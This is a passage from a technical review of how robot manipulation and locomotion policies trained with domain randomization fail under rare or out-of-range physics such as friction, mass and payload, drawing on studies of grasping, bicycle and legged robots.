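Ordinary domain randomization puts one random ball in each simulated episode, while Ren and colleagues put in up to 200. The balls start with the same position and velocity but have different physical properties, and they pass through one another. The policy has to control all of them with the same plate movement. They spread out after the first bounce, so the policy immediately observes how its action affects many kinds of ball. A separate network compresses all the balls' positions and velocities into 64 numbers, which lets the same policy work with a single ball on the real robot.

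The reward at each step is averaged over all the balls, so one ball with unusual physics counts for 1/200 of the reward in a set of 200. The objective therefore gives rare physics no more weight than before. The policy did learn better, however. In a simulated test with noisy measurements of the ball, an ordinary policy succeeded 55% of the time. Running 50 times as many single-ball simulations raised this to 73%, while using sets of 50 balls, with the same total number of balls, raised it to 89%.

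On the physical arm, the policy trained on sets caught 41 of 60 balls, compared with 8 for the ordinary policy and 3 for a hand-written controller. Ren and colleagues attribute the ordinary policy's failures to its sensitivity to noise, which made the arm jerk and knock balls away. The policy trained on sets caught 13 of 15 ping-pong balls but only 7 of 15 foam balls. All four types of ball were within the training range for size, but without knowing their friction and restitution, one cannot tell whether the foam ball was a rare case. With only 15 throws of each type, some of the difference may also be luck.

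The simulated tests also leave the question open, because none breaks down its results by friction or restitution within the training range. Two added errors in sensing or joint movement, and the third used balls with a restitution of 0.7 to 0.8, outside that range. Training on sets helped in all three.

### Objects heavier than any in training

In *PiHand*, Berndt, Xie and colleagues (2026) do report results by mass and friction. They used reinforcement learning to train three policies for simulated hands to carry objects along a set path. The policies differed in how they explored. The full method built on movement patterns learned from recordings of people handling objects, the second policy used patterns of hand motion alone, and the third controlled the joints directly.

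Training fixed every object's density at 500 kg/m³ and its friction at 0.7. Objects of different sizes had different weights, but none was ever unusually heavy for its size, so all the changes below are outside the training conditions. These are success rates on objects the policies had not trained with:

| Condition | Full method | Hand motion only | Direct control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 72.4% | 62.8% | 58.5% |
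| Half the friction | 68.5% | 58.5% | 53.8% |
| Twice the mass | 71.4% | 40.3% | 48.2% |
| Four times the mass | 64.0% | 20.6% | 27.6% |

At four times the mass, the full method's success rate fell by 11.7% relative to its normal rate (about 8 percentage points), while the others' fell by 67.2% (about 42 points) and 52.8% (about 31 points).

The full method used the same hands and objects as the other policies, so its result shows that many of their failures were avoidable. Exploration during training made the difference, although each figure comes from a single training run. The result isn't evidence that the average-return objective caused the failures, because the full method also maximized expected return.

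In the table, doubling the mass lowered the second policy's score by more than 22 points, while halving the friction lowered it by 4. The two-finger formula doesn't predict this difference, since both changes double the squeeze required. The difference probably arises because a hand can support an object from below, which takes little friction, but extra weight still pulls the fingers and wrist away from their target positions. Berndt and colleagues changed one property at a time, so the effect of an object that is both heavy and slippery is unknown.

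*ROBOGATE* does vary friction and mass together. From 20,000 simulated attempts with a two-fingered gripper, it fits a formula for the friction at which success and failure are equally likely:

$$\mu^*(m) = \frac{1.469 + 0.419\,m}{3.691 - 1.400\,m},$$

with $m$ in kilograms. The friction required is about 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object. Above about 1.4 kg it exceeds 1.2, the highest friction tested. If slipping were the only problem, ten times the mass would need ten times the friction instead of twice as much. But lost grips made up only about 27% of the failures. The rest were timeouts, collisions and missed grasps.

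The boundary supports the idea that weight and friction have to be tested together, but it is not evidence about training because the controller was a hand-written script. The difficult region was also not rare in the main test. The draws were logarithmic, so about a fifth of them combined friction below 0.3 with mass above 0.5 kg.

Other comparisons test masses outside the training range. *D-REX* (2026) examines CrossDex, a reinforcement learning method that randomized object mass from 0.5 to 1.5 kg and succeeded in 89% of simulated grasps. The physical test used three versions of one object, all lighter than 0.5 kg. *D-REX*'s own policy, which learns from human demonstrations and receives an estimate of the mass, succeeded consistently on all three. The mass estimate may well have helped, but CrossDex never trained on masses this low.

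### Searches over shape and appearance

Failure searches have also found serious weaknesses in manipulation policies. In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched for small changes to an object's shape that made a policy fail. One policy, which inserts a plug into a socket, succeeded 96% of the time in simulation with the original plug, but only 25% and 45% of the time with two altered ones.

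They then 3D-printed the altered plugs and ran 40 physical trials with each. Success fell from 90% with the original plug to 22.5% with one altered plug and 55% with the other. A similar search against a system that predicts grasps found a mustard bottle shape that cut success in physical grasping from 80% to 30%, and a screwdriver shape that cut it from 90% to 35%.

Further training in simulation, on the original plug and one altered plug at a time, raised physical success on the altered plugs to 90% and 82.5%, so the altered shapes were feasible. Training on the first altered plug lowered simulated success with the original from 96% to 87.5%, but training on the second left it at 96%.

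These experiments vary shape and keep the dynamics parameters fixed, so they provide no evidence about rare friction or mass. They are good evidence that a policy with a high success rate can still fail severely on nearby shapes, and that such failures can carry over to a physical robot. Goel and colleagues didn't estimate how often such shapes would occur, and the policy had not trained on them.

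*RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan and colleagues, 2024) searched for failures under changes in lighting, colours, table appearance and choice of object, mostly in policies trained by imitation. Further training on the failures it found raised one policy's accuracy from 67.9% to 92.8%. Training on all known failures instead reached 85.5% with about seven times as much data. This supports using a search to choose training cases, but again the cases don't involve rare dynamics.

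### Policies trained by imitation

Many current manipulation policies learn to copy human demonstrations instead of maximizing a return. The usual method minimizes the average difference between the policy's actions and the demonstrator's. Part of the earlier argument still applies, because a large error on a slippery object adds little to that average if slippery objects appear in one demonstration in 1,000. The statistics of testing and the physics of slipping also still apply.

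Trade-offs over reward don't apply to imitation policies. A penalty for squeezing doesn't teach an imitation policy a weaker grip, and a larger penalty for drops would have no effect on it. Its engineers would instead need more demonstrations with heavy or slippery objects. If people record the demonstrations with one robot and a few familiar objects, unusual physical conditions are also more likely to be missing from the data entirely than to be rare in it.

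Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show in *APEX* that a change in dynamics can cause failures even when the policy's commands are perfect. They replayed expert demonstrations on simulated arms whose joint controllers had the wrong stiffness and damping. The joints missed their targets by about 25 to 35 milliradians, and only 62.5% of the replays succeeded. An error of 30 milliradians in a single joint moves a gripper half a metre from that joint by 15 mm, and one of the tasks was inserting a peg with only 3 mm of clearance around it.

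Three types of imitation policy scored 0% on the peg task with these settings. Adding a correction between the policy and the joint controllers raised their scores to only 11%, 3% and 2%. But the correction raised overall success for replayed demonstrations to 81.3%, so many of the replay failures had been avoidable. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could also fail under this kind of mismatch if its training had not included any.

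*WasserMan* (2026), a benchmark for underwater manipulation, checks that each altered task is feasible by having an expert controller complete it. Reducing the mass and inertia of the robot's arm by 20% cut a learned policy's success at turning a valve from 83.3% to 58.9%. The estimated drop is 24.4 percentage points, with a wide 95% interval of 4.4 to 43.3. A tester who tried only heavier arms, because a lighter one sounds easier to control, could have missed this failure. Because the expert controller could complete the altered task, the failure was avoidable, but the result doesn't show that the change was rare in the policy's training.

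### An experiment with heavy, slippery objects

There is little direct evidence that manipulation policies fail in rare regimes inside their training range. The closest case is *Real-IKEA* (2026), which trained policies with reinforcement learning and domain randomization and tested saved versions at three levels of joint resistance. Versions that had overfitted to particular physics often collapsed at the highest resistance, while one version succeeded nearly 100% of the time at all three levels.

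High resistance was therefore feasible, and the successful version handled it without losing success at the other levels. This suggests unstable training more than a trade-off in the objective. The researchers identified the best version from these same tests, so its score would probably be slightly lower on new episodes. It would also matter whether the highest resistance was common, rare or absent in training.

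A clearer experiment could use *GOTT*'s ranges with a contact rule under which the object's friction matters. Researchers would train several policies for average return, then test each on a grid of ten mass values and ten friction values. At 1,000 episodes per cell, this would take 100,000 episodes per policy. They would count drops separately from timeouts and record how hard the fingers squeezed. The heaviest, most slippery cell makes up 1% of the training draws. If the hand's friction and motor stiffness also had to be in their lowest tenths, the probability would fall to one in 10,000.

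They would also have to exclude episodes in which the object is lost before the policy can act. Berndt and colleagues faced this problem in a test where one hand passes an object to the other. When they held the hands still in each of 1,442 recorded starting grasps, the object moved less than 5 cm in half a second in only 160 of them. This filter is strict, since a policy might have saved some of the other grasps by tightening its grip.

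If drops clustered in the corner, the researchers could separate the possible causes as for falls. They could train a specialist in the corner and two general policies, one for CVaR and one for average return with the same number of extra episodes. If even the specialist dropped the objects, they could compare the grip force required with the most the fingers can apply.

A physical version would cost less than a test on a walking robot, because dropping an object onto a padded table does little damage. Researchers can weigh an object, add ballast and cover it with materials of known friction, so they would know the physical conditions of every failure. If the policy dropped 15% of the objects in the 1% corner and none elsewhere, 20 attempts there would have a 96% chance of producing at least one drop. Objects drawn at random from the training distribution would require about 2,000 attempts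 for a similar chance.

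## Reports from physical walking and riding robots

A physical robot's fall can't be an artifact of an unrealistic simulator, but its cause is harder to determine. All runs on one machine share nearly the same body mass, motor strength and joint friction, so even many runs reveal little about how the policy handles other values. Suppose 1% of the training draws are in a regime that depends on such properties, and real robots vary as much as the draws do. A fleet of ten robots would then have about a 10% chance of including one in that regime.

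When a robot falls, researchers can also seldom tell whether the physical condition involved was rare in training or absent from it. They can avoid part of this problem by imposing the condition themselves, as Shi and colleagues did when they added orientation errors on a physical ANYmal.

### Loads and floors that training did not cover

Some hardware tests use a load or a surface that training did not cover. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) used ordinary domain randomization to train a policy for a two-legged robot, then adapted it to extreme conditions, including a payload of 80% of the robot's weight and an oiled surface.

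The researchers first recorded how the robot moved under the new conditions, using several versions of the policy so that the data covered more than one way of walking. They trained a neural network to predict the robot's motion from these recordings, then trained the policy further with that network in place of the original simulator. They report that the result was competitive with conventional methods under these conditions. They present such changes in payload and friction as outside the randomized range, so the experiment tests conditions that were absent from training rather than rare in it.

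In *RPL* (2026), a humanoid completed an obstacle course in six of ten trials. One failure happened because the robot's payload swung on a hook and shifted the centre of mass further than the forces applied in training had. Weighing the payload beforehand would not have revealed this.

Robots do not always fall when conditions go beyond their training range. *Feedback-Modulated Harmonic Policies for Quadruped Locomotion* (2026) reports that a four-legged robot trained with only up to about 1.7 kg of added mass did not fall in any of six passes carrying 2.5 to 5.9 kg. Six passes without a fall are still compatible with a fall rate of up to 39%.

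Engineers can also choose the wrong range of simulated masses or frictions for training. *Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (Danesh, Wabartha and colleagues, 2025) describes the effects on the gait of ANYmal-D, a four-legged robot. If the simulated robot is heavier than the real one, the policy learns to hold the body too high, and the real robot can tip over. If the simulated robot is lighter, the real one crouches, which risks foot collisions and wears out the joints. If the simulation has too much friction, the policy learns to rely on grip that the real floor does not provide, and the robot slips.

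Danesh and colleagues point out that checking the return in simulation misses all three problems. This happens because the simulated test uses the same wrong range as training, not because averaging dilutes rare failures. Even the worst-case return over that range could look fine, and training for CVaR or the worst case would not help.

They show pictures of the three gaits but give no counts and do not say whether they saw the gaits on the robot or in simulation. They report no failures in their hardware trials. The robot walked for 60 seconds at a time on concrete, carpet and coated terrazzo, and it carried a 3 kg payload. Their method had earlier rejected a policy trained with at most 1 kg of added or removed mass, because the networks that predict its return gave predictions that differed too much on recordings from the real robot. Widening the range to 3 kg either way brought the difference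 below their threshold. They report no hardware trial of the rejected policy, so it is unclear whether the robot would have fallen.

### A bicycle robot on a mountain trail

Jenelten, Ishtaweera and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot*, give an unusually full account of falls outdoors. Their two-wheeled robot made 79 runs on a mountain bike trail in Zurich over four days. They left out one day with ten runs and two runs that ended with the robot standing still, and sorted the other 67 by cause:

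| Main cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| Robot left the trail | 23 |
| Wheel slipped on dry gravel | 20 |
| Robot hit a root, thin trunk or other narrow obstacle | 14 |
| Robot's map of the ground ahead was wrong | 10 |

Wheel slip is the cause of failure most directly tied to a dynamics parameter, friction. Slipping remained a problem even though training covered friction coefficients from 0.5 to 1.2, a range that Jenelten and colleagues call conservative.

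The way they drew the friction coefficients may have mattered as much as the range. A simulator uses a static coefficient until two surfaces start to slide, then a dynamic coefficient, which should be no higher than the static one. The standard routine in their simulator draws both uniformly and lowers the dynamic one if it exceeds the static one. This often makes the two equal, so they replaced it with a routine that draws the dynamic coefficient $d$ first and then draws the static one uniformly between $d$ and 1.2.

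The new rule makes low static friction rare. Under the standard routine, about 14% of draws have a static coefficient below 0.6. Under the new one, the share is

$$\frac{1}{0.7}\int_{0.5}^{0.6}\frac{0.6-d}{1.2-d}\,\mathrm{d}d \approx 1.1\%.$$

Friction is drawn once, at the start of training. If each of the 4,096 simulated robots gets one draw, only about 44 ever ride with friction this low.

Gravel on which a tyre starts to slide easily may have been rare in training because of the sampling rule, or absent because the simulated trail is a solid surface and real gravel rolls under a tyre. Jenelten and colleagues give no friction coefficient for the places where the robot slipped, so neither explanation can be ruled out. They also widened the randomized ranges slightly before the last day, so the same patch of gravel could have been outside the range in April and inside it in late May.

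Their simulated tests do not answer the question either, because none included slippery ground. They switched the randomization off for these tests and set friction to 0.85, the middle of its range. The policy from the last day survived 91% to 99% of these runs, depending on the difficulty of the trail.

Testing at a single setting can even make the worse policy look better. Jenelten and colleagues trained one policy with randomization and another with neither randomization nor sensor noise, then tested both in simulation with the randomization off. The policy trained without randomization survived 95% of runs on the easiest trails and 88% on the hardest, compared with 94% and 78% for the policy trained with it. On the physical robot, policies trained without randomization vibrated strongly and fell immediately. Their training contained only one physical setting, which the real robot did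 not match, so this was not a failure under rare conditions. The missing sensor noise may also have contributed.

An indoor course with a ramp, a gap and a staircase allowed a closer comparison. The policy succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and in eight of ten physical ones. With a true success rate of 99% on the robot, the chance of two or more failures in ten runs would be below 1%, so the policy probably does perform worse on the robot than in simulation. Both falls came just after landing. The landing depends on speed and angle at take-off, but Jenelten and colleagues do not link the falls to a particular parameter.

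During development, one move worked only in simulation. When the robot crossed the ramp too slowly, its rear wheel hit the edge of the stairs. The simulated robot could carry on, but the same impact burst tyres and broke rims on the physical one. No measure of simulated return can reflect such damage unless the simulator models it.

### What a survival curve adds

The trail is 969 m long and the robot's longest run was 242 m, so its success rate for the whole trail was zero on every day. A survival curve instead gives the estimated share of runs still upright after each distance. Jenelten and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method, which comes from medical statistics:

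$$S(x) = \prod_{x_i \le x}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right),$$

where $x_i$ is a distance at which at least one robot fell, $d_i$ is the number of falls there and $n_i$ is the number of runs that had got that far.

Suppose four of five runs end in falls at 20, 50, 90 and 120 m, and an operator stops the fifth at 60 m with the robot upright. The survival curve drops to 4/5 = 80% at 20 m and to 4/5 × 3/4 = 60% at 50 m. The stopped run is then removed from the count but not recorded as a fall. Two runs remain, and one of them falls at 90 m, so the curve drops to 30%. Counting the stopped run as a failure would put survival to 100 m at 20%, and discarding it entirely would put it at 25%.

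The shape of the curve can also help explain why a robot falls. Two robots might each survive 100 m in half of their runs, but the first either falls within 20 m or does not fall at all, while the second is equally likely to fall on every metre. At 200 m, the first still survives half of its runs and the second only a quarter. A curve would be expected to drop early and then level off if some runs had physics that the policy could not handle. A difficult obstacle near the start would give the same shape, so a tester also needs to know where each fall happened.

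Comparing curves between days can show that the robot or its surroundings changed, but not what changed. On 24 April the median distance was 25 m on the lower part of the trail and 6 m on the upper part. Two weeks later it was at least 74 m on both. A worn tyre or a weak motor could cause distances as short as those on 24 April. In this case the trees had grown new leaves, and the vision system marked 12% of the path the robot drove as impassable, up from 3% on the first day. Before the next outing, Jenelten and colleagues retrained the vision system on new footage and changed how it filled gaps in its map.

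### Safety limits that held only in simulation

A robot can do something dangerous without falling, and the reward may not reflect the danger. On the Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot, too much joint movement can make the legs hit each other. As and colleagues therefore counted every step in which any joint went beyond 75% of its maximum angle in either direction, and set a limit on the expected total.

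As and colleagues trained policies in simulation with five random seeds and tested each policy in ten trials on the robot. Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization stayed within the limit in simulation but exceeded it by a wide margin on the robot, while those trained with the extra penalty for disagreement between simulators stayed within it in both. Rewards dropped by similar amounts on the robot for both kinds of policy, so comparing rewards would have missed the difference. The researchers saw the same pattern with a second training algorithm and on a remote-controlled race car, where they tested each policy five times.

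These results favour the penalty, although the researchers partly tuned its size on the robots. They started with a large value and lowered it until the measured cost came close to the limit.

A method called RAMU did much worse on the Go1: the robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest. RAMU protects against bad outcomes with risk measures from the same family as CVaR, but its policy was trained in a single simulated environment. As and colleagues think the lack of randomization is the main reason for the poor result, and note that RAMU might transfer better if combined with randomization.

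Two explanations could account for the broken limits. The real robot may resemble one of a few simulated settings where the average hid a high cost, or the simulator may leave out physics that affects the robot. A tester could check by comparing the simulated cost in each setting with the cost measured on the robot. If none came close, the simulator would have to be leaving something out.

In a simulated version of the car task, As and colleagues trained the policy in a simple model of the car and tested it in a more detailed one with tyre forces and motor dynamics. The policy still broke the limit after they widened the training range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9. The likely cause was missing physics, because varying the throttle in the simple model cannot reproduce the effects that the model leaves out.

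### Choosing among policies with similar rewards

Reward usually levels off long before training ends, but the policy keeps changing, so engineers can choose among many saved versions with similar average rewards. Khor and Weng tested such versions on a single Unitree G1, so differences between the results reflect the policies and chance rather than variation in the robot's mass or motors. In two of the comparisons, their worst-case estimate predicted the real ranking better than simulated averages did.

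To compute it, they run the policy in a simulator and record the fraction of time $q(s)$ that it spends in each state $s$, where a state is a combination of reward terms for posture, joint speed and so on. They then look for other fractions $\rho(s)$ that make the average reward as low as possible without differing too much from $q$:

$$\min_{\rho}\; \sum_s \rho(s)\,\psi(s) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_s \frac{\rho(s)^2}{q(s)} - 1 \le k, \qquad \sum_s \rho(s) = 1, \qquad \rho(s) \ge 0.$$

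Here $\psi(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $k$ sets how far $\rho$ may move from $q$.

Suppose one policy earns 1 point on 98% of its steps and wobbles on the other 2%, earning nothing. Another earns 0.97 on every step. The first has the higher average, 0.98. With $k = 2.5$, the value that worked best in Khor and Weng's first test, the wobbling steps can get up to 24% of the weight instead of 2%. The first policy's estimate then drops to 0.76, while the second's stays at 0.97.

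Khor and Weng also offer a proof that this estimate ranks policies at least as reliably as the simulated average. The proof relies on the claim that the new weights never increase the variance of the reward. In the example above, the weights raise it from about 0.02 to 0.18, so the proof does not hold in general, and the evidence for the method comes from its small experiments.

The method reweights moments, not dynamics parameters. It can emphasize a stumble that happened in the simulator, but it gives no weight to a state the policy never reached. If the simulated floor is never slippery, a policy that falls on slippery floors can still get a favorable estimate. Applying the same formula to parameter settings, with $q$ as the training distribution and $\psi$ as the average return in each setting, would address rare physics more directly.

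### Records that would identify a rare regime

None of these hardware studies documents a fall under physical conditions known to be in the policy's training distribution but rarely sampled. They also include no fall traced to ice, a low battery or worn feet, although all of these change the physics. Better records could make it possible to diagnose such falls.

To explain a fall, engineers first need a log of the sensor readings, commands and actions that preceded it, along with the battery voltage, motor temperatures and payload. They also need the exact version of the policy and the distribution it trained on, including the rule for drawing each parameter. Depending on that rule, a condition can be common or rare within the same range, as with the bicycle's friction.

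After a fall, engineers can easily weigh the robot and its load, and measure friction by pulling a weighted spare tyre or foot across the ground with a spring scale. If a tyre pressed down with 100 N starts to slide when pulled with 55 N, the static friction coefficient is 0.55. For the bicycle's final policy, that would be within the training range but in the lowest 1.1% of draws. A coefficient of 0.4 would be below the range.

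Engineers can estimate the other parameters by searching for simulator settings that reproduce the logged motion. In simulation, an unstable robot soon diverges from its recording even when the parameters are almost right, so the search should compare many short stretches rather than one long replay. Slips are useful for this search because friction affects the motion most clearly during a slip. Several settings may fit equally well, and engineers should keep all of them.

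Engineers could also use the neural network that Dai and colleagues trained to judge how unusual the physics of a fall was. One part of the network turns simulator parameters into a short list of numbers, and another part learns to estimate the same numbers from recorded motion. Engineers could compare the numbers estimated from a logged fall with those from 100,000 training draws. Dai and colleagues use the numbers to predict motion and have not tested them for this purpose.

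The next step is to run the policy many times in the simulator at the fitted settings and at ordinary ones:

| Fitted physics | Policy in the simulator | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the training range | Falls often | Training never included the condition |
| Inside the range, seldom drawn | Falls often there, seldom elsewhere | Rare regime |
| Inside the range, often drawn | Falls often | Common weakness that ordinary testing should have found |
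| Any | Seldom falls | Bad luck, or an effect that the simulator lacks |

If the result points to a rare regime, a specialist policy trained at the fitted settings can show whether the fall was avoidable.

Engineers should keep the same records for runs without a fall. Ten slips on ground with a friction coefficient below 0.6 would be alarming if the robot had crossed such ground 12 times, and much less so if it had crossed it 10,000 times. Jenelten and colleagues have published sensor recordings of the six runs that together covered the trail. Recordings of the other 73, with friction measured where the wheels slipped, would allow other researchers to try this diagnosis on real falls.
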